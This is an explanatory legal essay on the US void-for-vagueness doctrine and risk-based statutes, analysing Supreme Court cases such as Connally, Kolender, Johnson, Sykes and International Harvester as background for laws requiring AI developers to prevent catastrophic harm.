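# Vagueness limits on laws that require estimating risk, and duties to prevent AI catastrophe

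## Why a court can strike down a law for being vague

In United States constitutional law, a statute is void for vagueness when it is so unclear that people cannot tell what it forbids, or so loose that officials can enforce it however they like. Courts refuse to apply such a statute, and over the past century they have used the rule against a wage law, a price law, loitering laws, a flag law and federal penalties for indecent television. Laws that depend on an estimate of risk raise this problem because the duty or penalty begins only when somebody judges a harm likely enough, and people judge likelihood differently. Recent American laws and bills on artificial intelligence are of this kind. They direct the companies that train the most capable models to deal with the risk of a catastrophe, meaning mass death or injury or very large damage.

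### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Judges derive the rule against vague laws from the Fifth Amendment, under which no person may "be deprived of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and from the Fourteenth, which holds state and local governments to the same standard. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision that rested on estimates of risk. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a criminal law violates the due process guarantee if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it is so lacking in standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

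The standard example of a law that fails to give notice is the Oklahoma wage law in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Contractors on state projects had to pay laborers at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality where the work is performed". A violation carried a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in jail, and each day counted as a new offense. General Construction was building bridges, including one near the town of Cleveland, Oklahoma. The state's labor commissioner complained that the company was paying laborers $3.20 a day when the current rate there was $3.60.

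But the commissioner's own survey of employers around Cleveland had found daily wages from $3.00 to $4.05. The company paid its 25 laborers between $3.20 and $6.50, and all but six of them already got $3.60 or more. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Court, found no way to tell whether the current rate was the lowest of these figures, the highest, or some average, because the legislature had assumed a single rate where there was a range. The word "locality" was also unclear. Two men walking away from the bridge would hardly agree on where they had left its locality, and an Oklahoma court had defined the word as "vicinity" or "neighborhood", which only offered "a choice of uncertainties". Sutherland wrote that a law lacks the first essential of due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. Justices Holmes and Brandeis agreed with the result on the narrower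 ground that the company was not breaking the law by any measure available around Cleveland.

Sutherland accepted that a law can be valid despite some inexact wording, and he conceded that the line between the laws the Court had upheld and those it had struck down was sometimes hard to state. He said some of the upheld laws used words with a technical meaning that the people they governed knew well, or words with a settled meaning in the common law (the body of rules that judges have built up case by case), even if estimates of degree might differ. Others were upheld because their text or subject supplied "a standard of some sort". Much of the later argument about words like "substantial risk" is over whether they fit one of these categories.

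The objection to arbitrary enforcement concerns how officials act rather than how citizens do, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). A California law made it a misdemeanor to loiter or wander the streets and refuse to identify oneself to police when the circumstances suggested a danger to public safety. California's appeals court had interpreted the law to require "credible and reliable" identification. Between March 1975 and January 1977, police detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about 15 times. Prosecutors charged him twice and won one conviction.

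The officer decided what a person had to produce to satisfy the law. At oral argument, the state's lawyers confirmed that a suspect was in violation unless the officer was satisfied. Depending on the officer, a jogger without papers might only have to give a name and address, or might have to answer a series of questions about the route he had run. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that this gave the police almost complete discretion over who could walk on. She also wrote that, of the two grounds, the requirement that a legislature set minimal guidelines for enforcement is more important than notice.

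That ranking reflects a concern about who makes the law. O'Connor traced the concern to an 1876 opinion in which the Court warned against a legislature that would "set a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leave judges to pick out the guilty. Justice Neil Gorsuch put it more bluntly in *United States v. Davis* (2019), a case about extra prison time for gun crimes. He opened his opinion, reproduced in *Sentencing Guideline* (Hawkins 2019), by writing that "a vague law is no law at all", because only elected representatives may write new federal crimes and a vague statute hands that job to somebody else. So a court could strike down a vague law even if every citizen had a lawyer, because no lawyer can predict a standard that depends on an officer's own judgment.

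In *Johnson*, Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that the prisoner should win, but he relied on an ordinary reading of the statute. He also questioned whether due process originally had anything to do with vagueness, though he did not decide the question. His doubt about the doctrine is a minority position, and he had previously joined the Court in applying the modern rule.

### What "void" means, and who can ask for it

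Before striking down a law for vagueness, judges should see whether a fair narrow reading would cure the problem. If none is available, their role is "to treat the law as a nullity and invite Congress to try again" rather than to repair the law themselves, as Gorsuch wrote in *Davis* (quoted in Resch's *SCOTUS Announces Death of 'Categorical Approach'*). The legislature can then pass a clearer version. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, suggests that California's identification law might have fared differently if it had listed acceptable documents.

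Courts often strike down only a few words of a law. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court removed one clause from a definition and left the rest of the federal act in force. Even a narrow ruling can have large effects, though. The provision at issue in *Davis* had added 25 years to the two defendants' sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court says law imposing extra prison time for ‘crime of violence’* (2019), and Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that thousands of inmates convicted of violent gun crimes would probably go free.

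A defendant can raise a vagueness claim at trial or at sentencing. A person can also sue without waiting to be charged. General Construction sued after the commissioner threatened to enforce the wage law, and won an order stopping him. Lawson also sued, and the justices thought 15 stops in under two years were enough to show a "credible threat" of another.

It is less clear when a person may challenge a whole law. An as-applied challenge claims only that the law is too unclear for this person's conduct, while a facial challenge claims that it is invalid in general. Courts usually prefer as-applied challenges but are more open to facial ones where free speech is at stake. Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Kolender*, thought Lawson's facial challenge should have failed because some conduct plainly broke the law. For example, a suspect who refuses to tell an officer his name knows that he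 has not identified himself. White thought a law was void on its face only if it was vague in every possible application. The majority disagreed, and in *Johnson* a majority again refused to uphold a vague provision just because it clearly covered a few cases. However, the Congressional Research Service describes the case law on facial challenges outside the speech context as not entirely clear. It also says the bar for any vagueness finding is high, because courts presume that acts of Congress are valid.

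The rule covers statutes that fix sentences, such as the clause in *Johnson*, as well as those that define crimes. It also covers civil laws, though judges ask for less precision when the penalties are milder. Thomas's survey of past cases includes a law under which people lost their jobs in public institutions but faced no criminal punishment.

Companies can also challenge rules as vague. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012) concerned a federal agency that for years had treated a single swear word or a brief moment of nudity on air more leniently than repeated instances. In 2004 the agency adopted a stricter policy and applied it to programs that Fox and ABC had already broadcast. It ordered each of 45 ABC stations to pay $27,500 over about seven seconds of nudity. The justices ruled for the broadcasters because the agency's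 policy when the programs aired had not given them notice that such brief moments could be punished. The statute had not changed, and the lack of notice came from how the agency interpreted it.

Justice Anthony Kennedy also wrote in that case that a rule is vague if it is unclear which fact must be proved, but not just because a fact may be difficult to prove. This distinction is directly relevant to laws that require estimating risk.

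### The parts of a risk-based duty

A risk-based duty is a legal duty or penalty that applies when the judged likelihood of some harm is high enough. One example is the crime of reckless endangerment, which exists in many American states. The wording varies, but a person generally commits it by knowingly disregarding a substantial risk of killing or seriously injuring someone else, even if nobody gets hurt. Suppose a man shoots a rifle at bottles on his back fence, and a public footpath runs behind the fence. He hits no one, and a neighbor calls the police.

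The harm is the easier part of the law to apply, because jurors can recognize death and serious injury and do not have to weigh embarrassment or lost business. The phrase "harm to the public welfare" would have left far more open to interpretation.

The next step is to estimate the likelihood of harm, which depends on what conduct is being assessed. For the man with the rifle, it is the chance that those shots, on that afternoon, would hit someone on that path. The estimate would be higher if it covered many afternoons of shooting. If each afternoon carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a walker, and the afternoons are independent, then 200 of them carry a chance of about 18 percent (one minus 0.999 to the power of 200). Reckless endangerment mostly avoids this difficulty because prosecutors charge a particular act on a particular occasion.

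The threshold is the likelihood at which the law begins to apply. Here the risk must be "substantial", with no number attached. One juror might draw the line at one chance in ten and another at one in a thousand, and the judge will not give them a figure. Many versions of the crime also require that the risk be unjustifiable, so the jury has to weigh the man's reasons for shooting as well as the odds.

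Legislatures usually don't specify what evidence or method a jury must use to estimate a risk, such as accident statistics or a formula. Witnesses describe how many people use the path, how high the fence is and how well the man shoots, and the jurors combine this with what they know of guns and footpaths. A statute could specify a test or a body of data, and it might have to for less familiar dangers.

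Several people estimate the risk, at different times. The man with the rifle does so first, before he fires, and he is the one who needs fair notice. A police officer and a prosecutor do so next. The jury does so months later, knowing how things turned out, although the legal question is how risky the shots were when he fired them. It matters whose estimate counts, because a law against creating a risk that the officer on the scene considers substantial would have the same defect as California's identification law, even if everyone clearly understood the word "substantial".

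Last, the law sets a consequence for crossing the line. For the man with the rifle, it may be jail. Under other laws, it could be a longer sentence for a different crime, a civil fine, a duty to file a report or an order to stop work. Judges demand more precision in the other parts of a law when the consequence can be prison.

Each undefined part of a law adds to its vagueness. Oklahoma's wage law left both the rate and the locality undefined, and Justice Sutherland called the result a "double uncertainty". The clause in *Johnson* left open both how to measure the risk and how much risk was enough. Reckless endangerment also states its threshold in words and leaves the method to the jury, but it is less uncertain because jurors share a great deal of experience with rifles and footpaths, and they are judging an act that really happened.

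Kennedy's distinction is harder to apply to estimates of risk than it first appears. A law is not vague just because it may be difficult to prove whether anyone was on the path that afternoon. A claim that the risk was one in fifty is different, because without some understanding of which evidence counts and what the estimate covers, two honest people can reach very different numbers, and it is not clear that either is mistaken about the facts. People get that understanding from ordinary life when the risk comes from bullets. But no one has a record of past cases to count for a catastrophe that an AI system might cause, and the estimate may concern a model that its developer has not yet released. The remaining questions are which parts of the estimate a legislature may leave open, and whether a law about AI catastrophe would leave open too many.

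## Johnson v. United States: estimating the risk of an imagined crime

The FBI began watching Samuel Johnson in 2010 because of his involvement in a white-supremacist group that agents suspected of planning terrorism. He told undercover agents that he had made explosives and planned to attack the Mexican consulate in Minnesota, "progressive bookstores" and liberals. He also showed them an AK-47 rifle and more than 1,000 rounds of ammunition. Johnson had earlier felony convictions, and he pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, a federal crime that normally carried at most 10 years in prison.

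He got 15 years because of the Armed Career Criminal Act, a 1984 federal law. If a person guilty of the gun crime has three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offense, the judge must impose at least 15 years and may impose life. Prosecutors counted three violent felonies on Johnson's record. According to a comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, they were an attempted robbery in 1999, a robbery in 2007 and possession of a short-barreled shotgun, also in 2007. The Supreme Court case was about the shotgun conviction.

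The Act counted a felony as violent if using or threatening force was part of its legal definition, or if it was burglary, arson, extortion or a crime involving explosives. A catch-all known as the residual clause also covered any felony that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury ...". Congress added this clause in 1986 to reach repeat offenders beyond robbers and burglars. Johnson's conviction could count only under the residual clause, because a person can possess a shotgun without using it or threatening anyone.

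Since *Taylor v. United States* (1990), federal judges applying the Act have used the categorical approach, which means they look at how the law defines the earlier crime and ignore how the offender committed it. For the residual clause, judges had to picture "the ordinary case" of the crime and decide whether the imagined offender put other people at serious risk. Johnson's sentencing judge therefore had to estimate how dangerous it typically is to illegally possess a shotgun like his in Minnesota. The judge could not consider that police had found the gun in a car in a parking lot, along with five bags of marijuana, after two people said Johnson had offered to sell them drugs.

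The trial judge decided that it was dangerous enough, and a federal appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case to settle only that point. But after hearing argument in November 2014, the justices told both sides to come back and argue whether the clause was too vague to enforce, a claim that Johnson had made in the lower courts and then dropped. In June 2015 they ruled for him. Justice Scalia wrote for six justices. Justices Kennedy and Thomas agreed with the result but not the reasoning, and Justice Alito dissented.

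### How dangerous is an attempted burglary?

Scalia objected that the residual clause combined uncertainty about how to estimate a crime's risk with uncertainty about how much risk made it a violent felony.

To estimate the risk, a judge had to decide what the ordinary case of the crime looks like, without guidance on how to do so. Scalia listed possible methods, taken from the appeals judge Alex Kozinski: a statistical analysis of reported cases, a survey, expert evidence, Google or gut instinct. He gave the example of witness tampering, where the typical offender might offer the witness a bribe or threaten violence.

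The judge then had to imagine what might happen after the crime. Breaking into a house or demanding money does not usually hurt anyone in itself. Burglary and extortion are dangerous because the burglar may run into a resident, or the extortionist may turn violent after making his demand. Since Congress had named both crimes as examples, the estimate had to include these later events and the behavior of people other than the offender.

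In *James v. United States* (2007), two Supreme Court justices imagined the same crime very differently. The Court held, by five votes to four, that attempted burglary in Florida was a violent felony. Alito, writing for the majority, thought a police officer, a security guard or a neighborhood-watch volunteer might spot an armed burglar, or a homeowner might chase him, leading to a violent encounter. Scalia, in dissent, thought that in the typical confrontation the occupant would yell "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar would run away.

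SCOTUSblog reported at the time that other versions had come up at oral argument. Florida's law covered the land around a house as well as the building. Justice David Souter asked whether a person who approached a fence to steal an apple from a tree on the other side would be guilty of attempted burglary, and the government's lawyer conceded that the person would be. But Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that attempts might be more dangerous than completed burglaries, since an attempt is by definition a failed burglary.

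The categorical approach excluded evidence of what James himself had done, so the estimate depended heavily on how the judge imagined the crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be burglar meets somebody in one attempt out of five, and three in ten of those meetings end in an injury. The risk is then 6 in 100. If he meets somebody in one attempt out of twenty, and one meeting in ten ends in an injury, the risk is 1 in 200. Neither pair of guesses is absurd, but the estimates differ by a factor of twelve.

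Even if the justices had agreed that the risk of injury was, say, 1 in 100, they would still have had to decide whether that was a serious potential risk. The phrase came after the four named kinds of crime, so the Court read it as a comparison with them, but the risk those crimes posed was also unclear. A burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one by day. An extortionist may threaten a beating in person or threaten by mail to reveal an embarrassing secret.

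Scalia allowed that either uncertainty might be tolerable by itself, but he thought that together they left judges with guesswork, which could not justify a sentence of 15 years to life. The combination is worse because a judge applying the residual clause had neither an actual event nor a settled threshold, while a jury judging the man with the rifle at least has real shots to consider. Two judges who disagreed about whether attempted burglary counted could not easily tell whether they disagreed about how dangerous the crime was or about what "serious" meant. A judge could also reach a desired result by adjusting either part of the estimate.

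Scalia did not say how much uncertainty due process allows, so it is hard to tell from *Johnson* alone whether courts should strike down a law with only one of these defects, or with milder versions of both.

### Four cases and four tests

By 2015 the justices had tried to apply the clause four times. Scalia used that record as evidence of vagueness, relying on a statement in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921) that persistent failure to establish a standard can be a sign of it.

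In *James*, Alito asked whether attempted burglary was about as risky as its "closest analog" among the named crimes, which was completed burglary. That test worked well enough for attempts, but most crimes have no obvious counterpart on the list. In his dissent, Scalia asked whether drunk driving was more like burglary, arson, extortion or a crime involving explosives.

The next year, in *Begay v. United States* (2008), the Court held that a crime had to resemble the crimes named in the statute in kind as well as in degree of risk. It found that drunk driving did not, because it typically does not involve "purposeful, violent, and aggressive conduct". A crime could therefore be very dangerous and still not count. Judges still had to imagine the typical offense, and now they also had to decide whether it was aggressive.

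This time the Supreme Court had data. *Chambers v. United States* (2009) concerned the Illinois crime of failing to report to prison, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission, a federal agency that writes sentencing guidelines for judges, had studied escapes at the suggestion of the appeals court in the same case, as it explained in its *Report on Federal Escape Offenses in Fiscal Years 2006 and 2007* (2008). The commission found 414 federal sentences under the escape guideline whose files had enough detail to analyze, according to a passage of the *Chambers* opinion reproduced by the law office of Norton Tooby. In 160 of them the offender had failed to report, either to begin a sentence (42) or to return after a temporary release (118). None of the 160 involved force or a threat of force, and five (3.1 percent) involved a dangerous weapon, according to *United States v. Jones*, a later decision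 of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit.

The government answered with three incidents over 30 years in which people had shot at officers trying to recapture them. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, replied with simple multiplication. The commission had found 160 cases in two years in the federal courts alone, whereas the government's three came from 30 years of state and federal cases. At the same pace, 30 years would produce about 2,400 federal cases, so three shootings would be about one in 800 even before adding state cases. Finding no violence in 160 cases is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2 in 100, by a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). Even so, *Chambers* was probably the best-supported of the four decisions. Scalia later wrote that it was weak as a test because no such report exists for most of the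 tens of thousands of state and federal crimes.

Marcus Sykes was convicted in Indiana of fleeing police in a vehicle. He had driven on the wrong side of the road and through yards with bystanders in them, broken through a fence and hit a house. In *Sykes v. United States* (2011), Justice Kennedy wrote for the Supreme Court majority that there was little doubt Sykes's own flight was violent. He said the question, however, was whether the crime was dangerous as a category. He thought common sense showed it was, because a fleeing driver dares the police to chase him. He then compared the rates of injury in police chases, burglaries and arsons.

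| Crime | Period | Incidents | Injuries | Injuries per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police chases | 2001–2007, 56 agencies | 7,737 | 313 (police and bystanders) | about 4 |
| Burglaries | average year, 2003–2007 | 3.7 million | 118,000 | 3.2 |
| Arsons | 2008 | 38,400 | 1,255 | 3.3 |

Kennedy concluded that fleeing police might be more dangerous than two of the crimes Congress had named. Scalia, dissenting, objected that the figures were untested. Most had first appeared in the government's brief to the Supreme Court, so no expert had faced questions about them in a trial court. He added that the police data might be skewed toward the rarer and riskier chases, and that some drivers might have caused the same injuries without a chase. He also found an older report, from the federal agency that had supplied the arson figures, suggesting about 1 injury per 100 arsons. This lower figure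 would have made police chases look even more dangerous by comparison, but it would also have cut the threshold set by arson to about a third, and many more crimes might then have counted as violent.

Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that Indiana's law covered drivers who merely failed to stop as well as those who led high-speed chases. One Indiana driver had broken it by going a mile at the speed limit before he pulled over. Kagan took the ordinary case to mean the most common one, and she noted that the police study could not show which kind of flight that was. Suppose that, of every 100 people who break the Indiana law, 90 just fail to stop and hurt nobody, while the other 10 race away and injure four people between them. The average is 4 injuries per 100 flights, the same as in the study, but the most common kind of flight injures nobody. A judge could take the ordinary risk to be either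 the average or zero. Kagan would have accepted the majority's intuition about dangerous chases if this had been Indiana's only such law. But the state had separate provisions for flights that created a substantial risk, caused serious injury or caused death, so she thought the basic offense was for the mildest cases.

Scalia also argued that statistics made the clause more vague. Fair notice has to exist before a court rules, and an ordinary citizen cannot know what studies of burglary and police chases will show. This objection is stronger than his complaints about the quality of the data because it would apply even to perfect data if the offender had no reason to know about it. By this reasoning, better evidence alone would not cure a vague risk standard.

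Kennedy's majority rejected Scalia's vagueness argument in *Sykes*, as the Court had done in *James*. Four years later Roberts, Breyer and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had all joined Kennedy's opinion, joined Scalia's in *Johnson*. Alito wrote in dissent that nothing had changed except that the Court was tired of these cases. Scalia answered that judges can often discover a mistake about vagueness only through experience, when the earlier decision fails to make later ones predictable. He also wrote that the parties had not fully briefed the issue in *James* or *Sykes*, and that neither opinion had considered the difficulty of estimating the risk of an imagined case.

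### Disagreement in the lower courts

Scalia also relied on the lower courts' record. He found it more telling that judges disagreed about what they were supposed to consider than that they disagreed about whether particular crimes counted. He gave the latter little weight, since even clear laws produce close cases.

For conspiracy, some judges looked only at the danger of the agreement itself, and others included the chance that the conspirators would carry it out. For battery of a police officer, which can include the slightest touch, some judges assumed that the encounter might turn violent, while others thought this insulted officers, who are trained to respond sensibly. For statutory rape, some judges concentrated on offenders much older than the victim, and others took into account couples close in age. More data about injuries would not settle these disputes, because they are about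 which facts belong in the estimate. A researcher would first have to know whether to count, for example, injuries from crimes that conspirators went on to commit.

Alito thought the Court had overstated the problem. He wrote that there was no dispute about many crimes, and that the Supreme Court saw a skewed sample because it mostly receives cases on which lower courts disagree. The justices also disagree about the constitutional right to confront witnesses, and nobody concludes that the right has no meaning. This is a fair reply to the argument that judges disagree about outcomes, but it is less persuasive against the argument that they disagree about method, although the Court's own changes of test must have caused some of the disagreement about method. Thomas similarly complained that the Court had damaged the clause through its own decisions and then held the damage against Congress.

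The crime in *Johnson* led to the same kind of dispute. Scalia asked whether the risk of possessing a short-barreled shotgun was only that it might go off by accident, or also that the owner might later use it in a crime. If later crimes counted, he could not tell how remote they could be.

Thomas argued that the risk was too remote. The gun hurts no one until somebody assembles, loads or uses it, and those are further voluntary acts outside the crime of possession. He contrasted this with fleeing police, where the offense itself provokes a confrontation. He compared it with possessing burglary tools, which the Court in *James* had treated as less dangerous than attempting a burglary. He also looked at reported cases, including one where police found a sawed-off shotgun in a locked cabinet in an empty house, one where they found it in the trunk of a car, and one where the gun had no firing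 pin.

Alito pictured gangsters using short-barreled shotguns. He wrote that people can hide one under a coat and fire it with one hand, and that law-abiding people do not typically own one. He added that 28 states made it a crime to have an unregistered one and that 11 others banned private possession entirely. Thomas and Alito both believed that judges could apply the clause in a principled way, but they reached opposite results on the only crime before them. Their disagreement strongly supports Scalia's point about ordinary cases, though it does not prove that the clause was unconstitutional.

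### Shades of red, and Alito's way out

The strongest practical argument for upholding the clause was that many other laws use similar wording. The government's lawyers filed a 99-page appendix of such state and federal laws, and Alito warned that if all of them were too vague, the decision was "a nuclear explosion".

Scalia's answer drew partly on a footnote from his dissent in *James*. The phrase "shades of red" is clear by itself, but it becomes confusing at the end of a list such as "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue", because navy blue makes the reader doubt what the phrase means. Similarly, Congress had put "serious potential risk" after four kinds of crime with little in common, and judges had to work out what level of risk they shared. Almost none of the laws in the appendix had such a list.

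Alito replied that the list set a low threshold. All four kinds of crime were dangerous to some degree, and if one was not very dangerous, then not much risk was needed. This reading would remove the confusion if judges knew how risky the least dangerous crime on the list was. But the figures in *Sykes* show how hard that is to determine, and most judges did not have even those figures.

Scalia gave more weight to another difference, which was that almost all the other laws require judging how risky a particular defendant's conduct was on a particular occasion. The U.S. Supreme Court said it did not generally doubt the constitutionality of such laws. The *Harvard Law Review* comment predicted that the effect of *Johnson* would be broader than the majority admitted but narrower than Alito feared. The Court later struck down similar clauses in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) and *Davis*.

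Alito used the distinction to argue for saving the clause. If the problem came from imagining an ordinary case, he reasoned, the Court could abandon that test, because Congress had never mentioned ordinary cases. He thought it was enough that the clause could reasonably refer to what the offender had actually done, since judges should look for a reading that saves a law before they strike it down. To support this reading, he noted that Congress had written "element" in the neighboring provision on force but "conduct" in the residual clause, and that similar phrases in other laws nearly always apply to real events. He also thought Congress was unlikely to have intended a test that judges found almost impossible to apply.

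Alito disagreed with lawyers who defend the categorical approach as kinder to defendants because it keeps prosecutors from digging up the details of old crimes. In his example, somebody gets hurt in 10 percent of the crimes under law A and 90 percent of those under law B. If judges look only at the category, a man who did something dangerous under law A might avoid the longer sentence, while a man whose crime under law B put nobody at risk would receive it. Judging the actual conduct would reverse both results.

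Alito's example also unintentionally shows how uncertain the threshold was. He assumed that a crime with a 10 percent injury rate might not meet it. But he had joined the majority in *Sykes*, where Kennedy treated about 4 injuries per 100 chases as enough because the rates for burglary and arson were slightly lower. By that measure law A would easily qualify, and both men would get the longer sentence.

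Scalia had three reasons for keeping the categorical approach. The government had not asked the Court to abandon it. The Act refers to a person who has three "convictions", which suggested to him that Congress wanted judges to look at the fact of conviction rather than the events behind it. Reconstructing an old crime would also be impractical, especially if the offender had pleaded guilty and no record of the facts survived.

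Alito answered each of these objections. He found it strange for the Court to ignore a reading because nobody had proposed it, when the justices had themselves revived a vagueness claim that Johnson had dropped. He thought it natural to say that a gang member who hid a sawed-off shotgun under his coat while hunting a rival has a conviction for a crime involving dangerous conduct. If the records were missing, he argued, the prosecution would fail to prove its case and the offender would avoid the longer sentence. Alito seems to have the better argument on this practical question, since the burden of proof would protect defendants. The textual question is closer, because his reading requires "conviction" to refer to more than the offense a court has recorded. He ended by hoping that Congress would take the majority at its word and either amend the list of crimes or abandon the categorical approach.

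### Does a clear case save a vague law?

Even under the categorical approach, Alito would have upheld the clause because some crimes, such as attempted rape, attempted arson and attempted kidnapping, plainly fell within it. Like Justice White in *Kolender*, he thought a facial challenge could succeed only if the law was vague in all its applications, at least outside free speech cases.

Scalia doubted that the supposedly easy cases were easy. The government had offered Connecticut's crime of rioting in a prison as an example. The crime sounds violent, but Connecticut defined it to include any disorder, strike or "organized disobedience to the rules", so the ordinary case might be a full riot, a food fight in the cafeteria or a group of prisoners refusing to move.

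Scalia replied mainly by citing two older cases. In *L. Cohen Grocery*, the Court struck down a federal law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for necessities, although a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly have been unreasonable. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), it struck down an ordinance that barred people on sidewalks from behaving in a way "annoying to persons passing by", although spitting in someone's face would clearly have been annoying. So a few obvious violations were not enough to save a law. If "vague in all its applications" was still the rule, Scalia wrote, it was a tautology, because once the Court held a law vague, it would call that law vague in every application regardless of the facts.

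Alito thought Scalia had misread both cases. *Coates* had rested largely on the freedom to assemble, which has special protection. In *L. Cohen Grocery* the Court had found no "ascertainable standard of guilt" at all, and later justices had said the price law could not constitutionally apply to any set of facts. Alito also cited *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Court rejected a shop's facial challenge to a local ordinance on the sale of certain items because the ordinance clearly covered at least some of what the shop sold. Scalia acknowledged that "some of our opinions" contained language supporting Alito, but he did not discuss *Hoffman Estates*.

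That omission is a real weakness in the majority's account of precedent, but the majority's reasoning is harder to fault. As the sugar example shows, nearly any vague word has an extreme case that everyone would agree on, so if one clear case could save a law, the vagueness doctrine would invalidate almost no laws. An earlier decision also supports Scalia. In a 1925 dispute over sugar contracts, the Court explained that the price law was defective because it demanded obedience to something so indefinite that it was really no standard at all. The law has that defect even when somebody charges a thousand dollars for sugar and the result is obvious.

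A separate rule limits who can challenge a law as vague. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about a federal ban on supporting terrorist groups, the Court said that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot object that it is vague for others. No justice cited *Holder* in *Johnson*. The two decisions are compatible if *Johnson* means only that a law can be vague even if it clearly covers some conduct, and *Holder* still determines who can bring the challenge. Johnson himself would have satisfied *Holder*, because the clause did not clearly cover possessing a short-barreled shotgun.

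Once the Court had declared the clause void, judges could no longer use it against anyone, including a man convicted of attempted rape, a result Alito considered startling. An offender whose crime was clearly covered therefore benefited from *Johnson*, even if *Holder* might have prevented him from winning the case himself. It is uncertain how much *Holder* still protects a law when the first challenger has clearly violated it. A company that had plainly ignored a duty under a new law could expect the government to raise *Holder* against it, while a company with a borderline case would have a better chance of being heard.

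### Thomas's history of the doctrine

Thomas did not fully accept either side of this argument. He thought a law with an "unmistakable core" of forbidden conduct was valid on its face, and that the residual clause had such a core. His wider doubts about the vagueness doctrine rest on its history.

That history begins with English judges, who read loose criminal laws narrowly. Parliament once made it a capital crime to steal "sheep, or other cattle". The judges applied the law only to sheep because they thought the other words were too loose to support a death sentence, so Parliament passed another law naming bulls, cows, oxen and so on. American judges did much the same. In 1815 Justice Bushrod Washington, sitting in a trial court, refused to recommend that a jury convict sailors of trying to "make a revolt" on a ship, because definitions of the phrase varied so widely. Eleven years later,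 writing for the Supreme Court, he decided that judges could define the offense themselves, and he defined it.

The Supreme Court first struck down a law for vagueness under the Fourteenth Amendment in 1914, in *International Harvester*. Thomas linked the timing to corporations, which had begun using that amendment to fight state regulation of matters such as railroad rates. In the following years the Court often used vagueness against economic laws, including the Oklahoma wage law. It was also striking down business regulations under a broader theory that due process protects certain freedoms from legislation altogether. When the justices stopped using that theory against business regulations, they also mostly stopped finding business laws vague, and instead applied the vagueness doctrine to laws about obscenity, gang membership and later abortion. Thomas suspected that judges had been using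 the doctrine, which he considered indefinite, to defeat laws they disliked.

Thomas's evidence that the modern form of the doctrine is recent seems solid, but its implications are less clear. An early judge who refused to apply an unclear law protected the accused much as a modern judge would. The main change is that a modern ruling also prevents the government from using the law against anyone else. Thomas acknowledged that scholars disagree about whether due process originally limited legislatures.

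## Real facts and imagined conditions: why most risk laws survive

Justice Scalia wrote in *Johnson* that the Supreme Court did not generally doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply words like "substantial risk" to real conduct. He relied on two opinions that Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had written about a century earlier, both in cases about businesses accused of manipulating prices. Holmes upheld one law even though a person could go to prison for misjudging a matter of degree, and struck down the other because it made sellers guess a price in a market that did not exist.

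### Turpentine and harvesters

The defendants in *Nash v. United States* (1913), a U.S. Supreme Court case, ran a company that bought turpentine in the South and sold it around the country and abroad. Prosecutors charged them under the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal law against conspiracies to restrain trade. The alleged plan included selling far below cost to ruin competitors, spreading false figures about turpentine stocks, and trying to bribe competitors' employees.

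In earlier cases against Standard Oil and American Tobacco, the Court had read the act to cover only agreements that restricted competition "unduly". The turpentine executives argued that a man could then go to prison because his honest judgment differed from that of a less competent jury. Holmes agreed that this could happen but saw nothing unconstitutional in it. He wrote that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree, meaning as a jury later estimates it.

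Holmes took his examples from homicide. A man who kills somebody by driving a car furiously into a crowd might be guilty of murder, however little he expected the death. A man who kills somebody by driving negligently down a street might be guilty of manslaughter, even if he thought he was being careful. Holmes quoted an older Massachusetts decision under which the crime depends on how dangerous the act was, judged by common experience in the circumstances the person knew about.

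The Sherman Act survived, but the executives still won because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict them on evidence that might have shown only cheating over the grading of goods.

A year later Holmes considered a law that Kentucky's courts had assembled from several sources. An 1890 statute made price-fixing a crime, and the state's 1891 constitution told legislators to stop trusts from pushing prices above or below "real value". A 1906 statute then let farmers pool their crops to get a better price, after tobacco growers complained that a combination of buyers was oppressing them. To reconcile these laws, the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that any group of sellers or buyers could control prices as long as prices stayed at real value. In *International Harvester Co. of America v. Commonwealth*, the court defined real value as market value "under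 fair competition, and under normal market conditions", and said that it would rise and fall with the cost of ingredients and labor.

Prosecutors in three counties won fines against International Harvester, which made farm machinery, for agreeing with other companies to sell harvesters above their real value. In its defense, the company offered evidence that since 1902 the cost of materials had risen 20 to 25 percent and the cost of labor 27.5 percent, while the price of its machines had risen only 10 to 15 percent. But the company could not rely on the cost of materials, because one of its subsidiaries supplied them more cheaply, and the savings from combining had supposedly outweighed all the increases.

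The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the convictions in *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914). Justice Holmes wrote that no human ingenuity could do what the law required of the company, which was to "think away the principal facts" and name a price for "an imaginary world". He distinguished this from the ordinary uncertainty of a jury trial, because even the sharpest businessman could not tell which influences on the price to count or how much each mattered.

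### Guessing a price

A hypothetical example shows why Kentucky's law was harder to follow than the Sherman Act. Suppose a company sold a harvester for $100 in 1902, of which $40 paid for materials, $30 for labor and $30 for everything else, including profit. In 1911 it charged $112.

If the law forbids charging "much more" than other local sellers, a company can find out what they charge, say $98, $101 and $104. It may not know whether a jury would consider $112 much more, but nobody disputes the other sellers' prices, and it can comply by charging $104.

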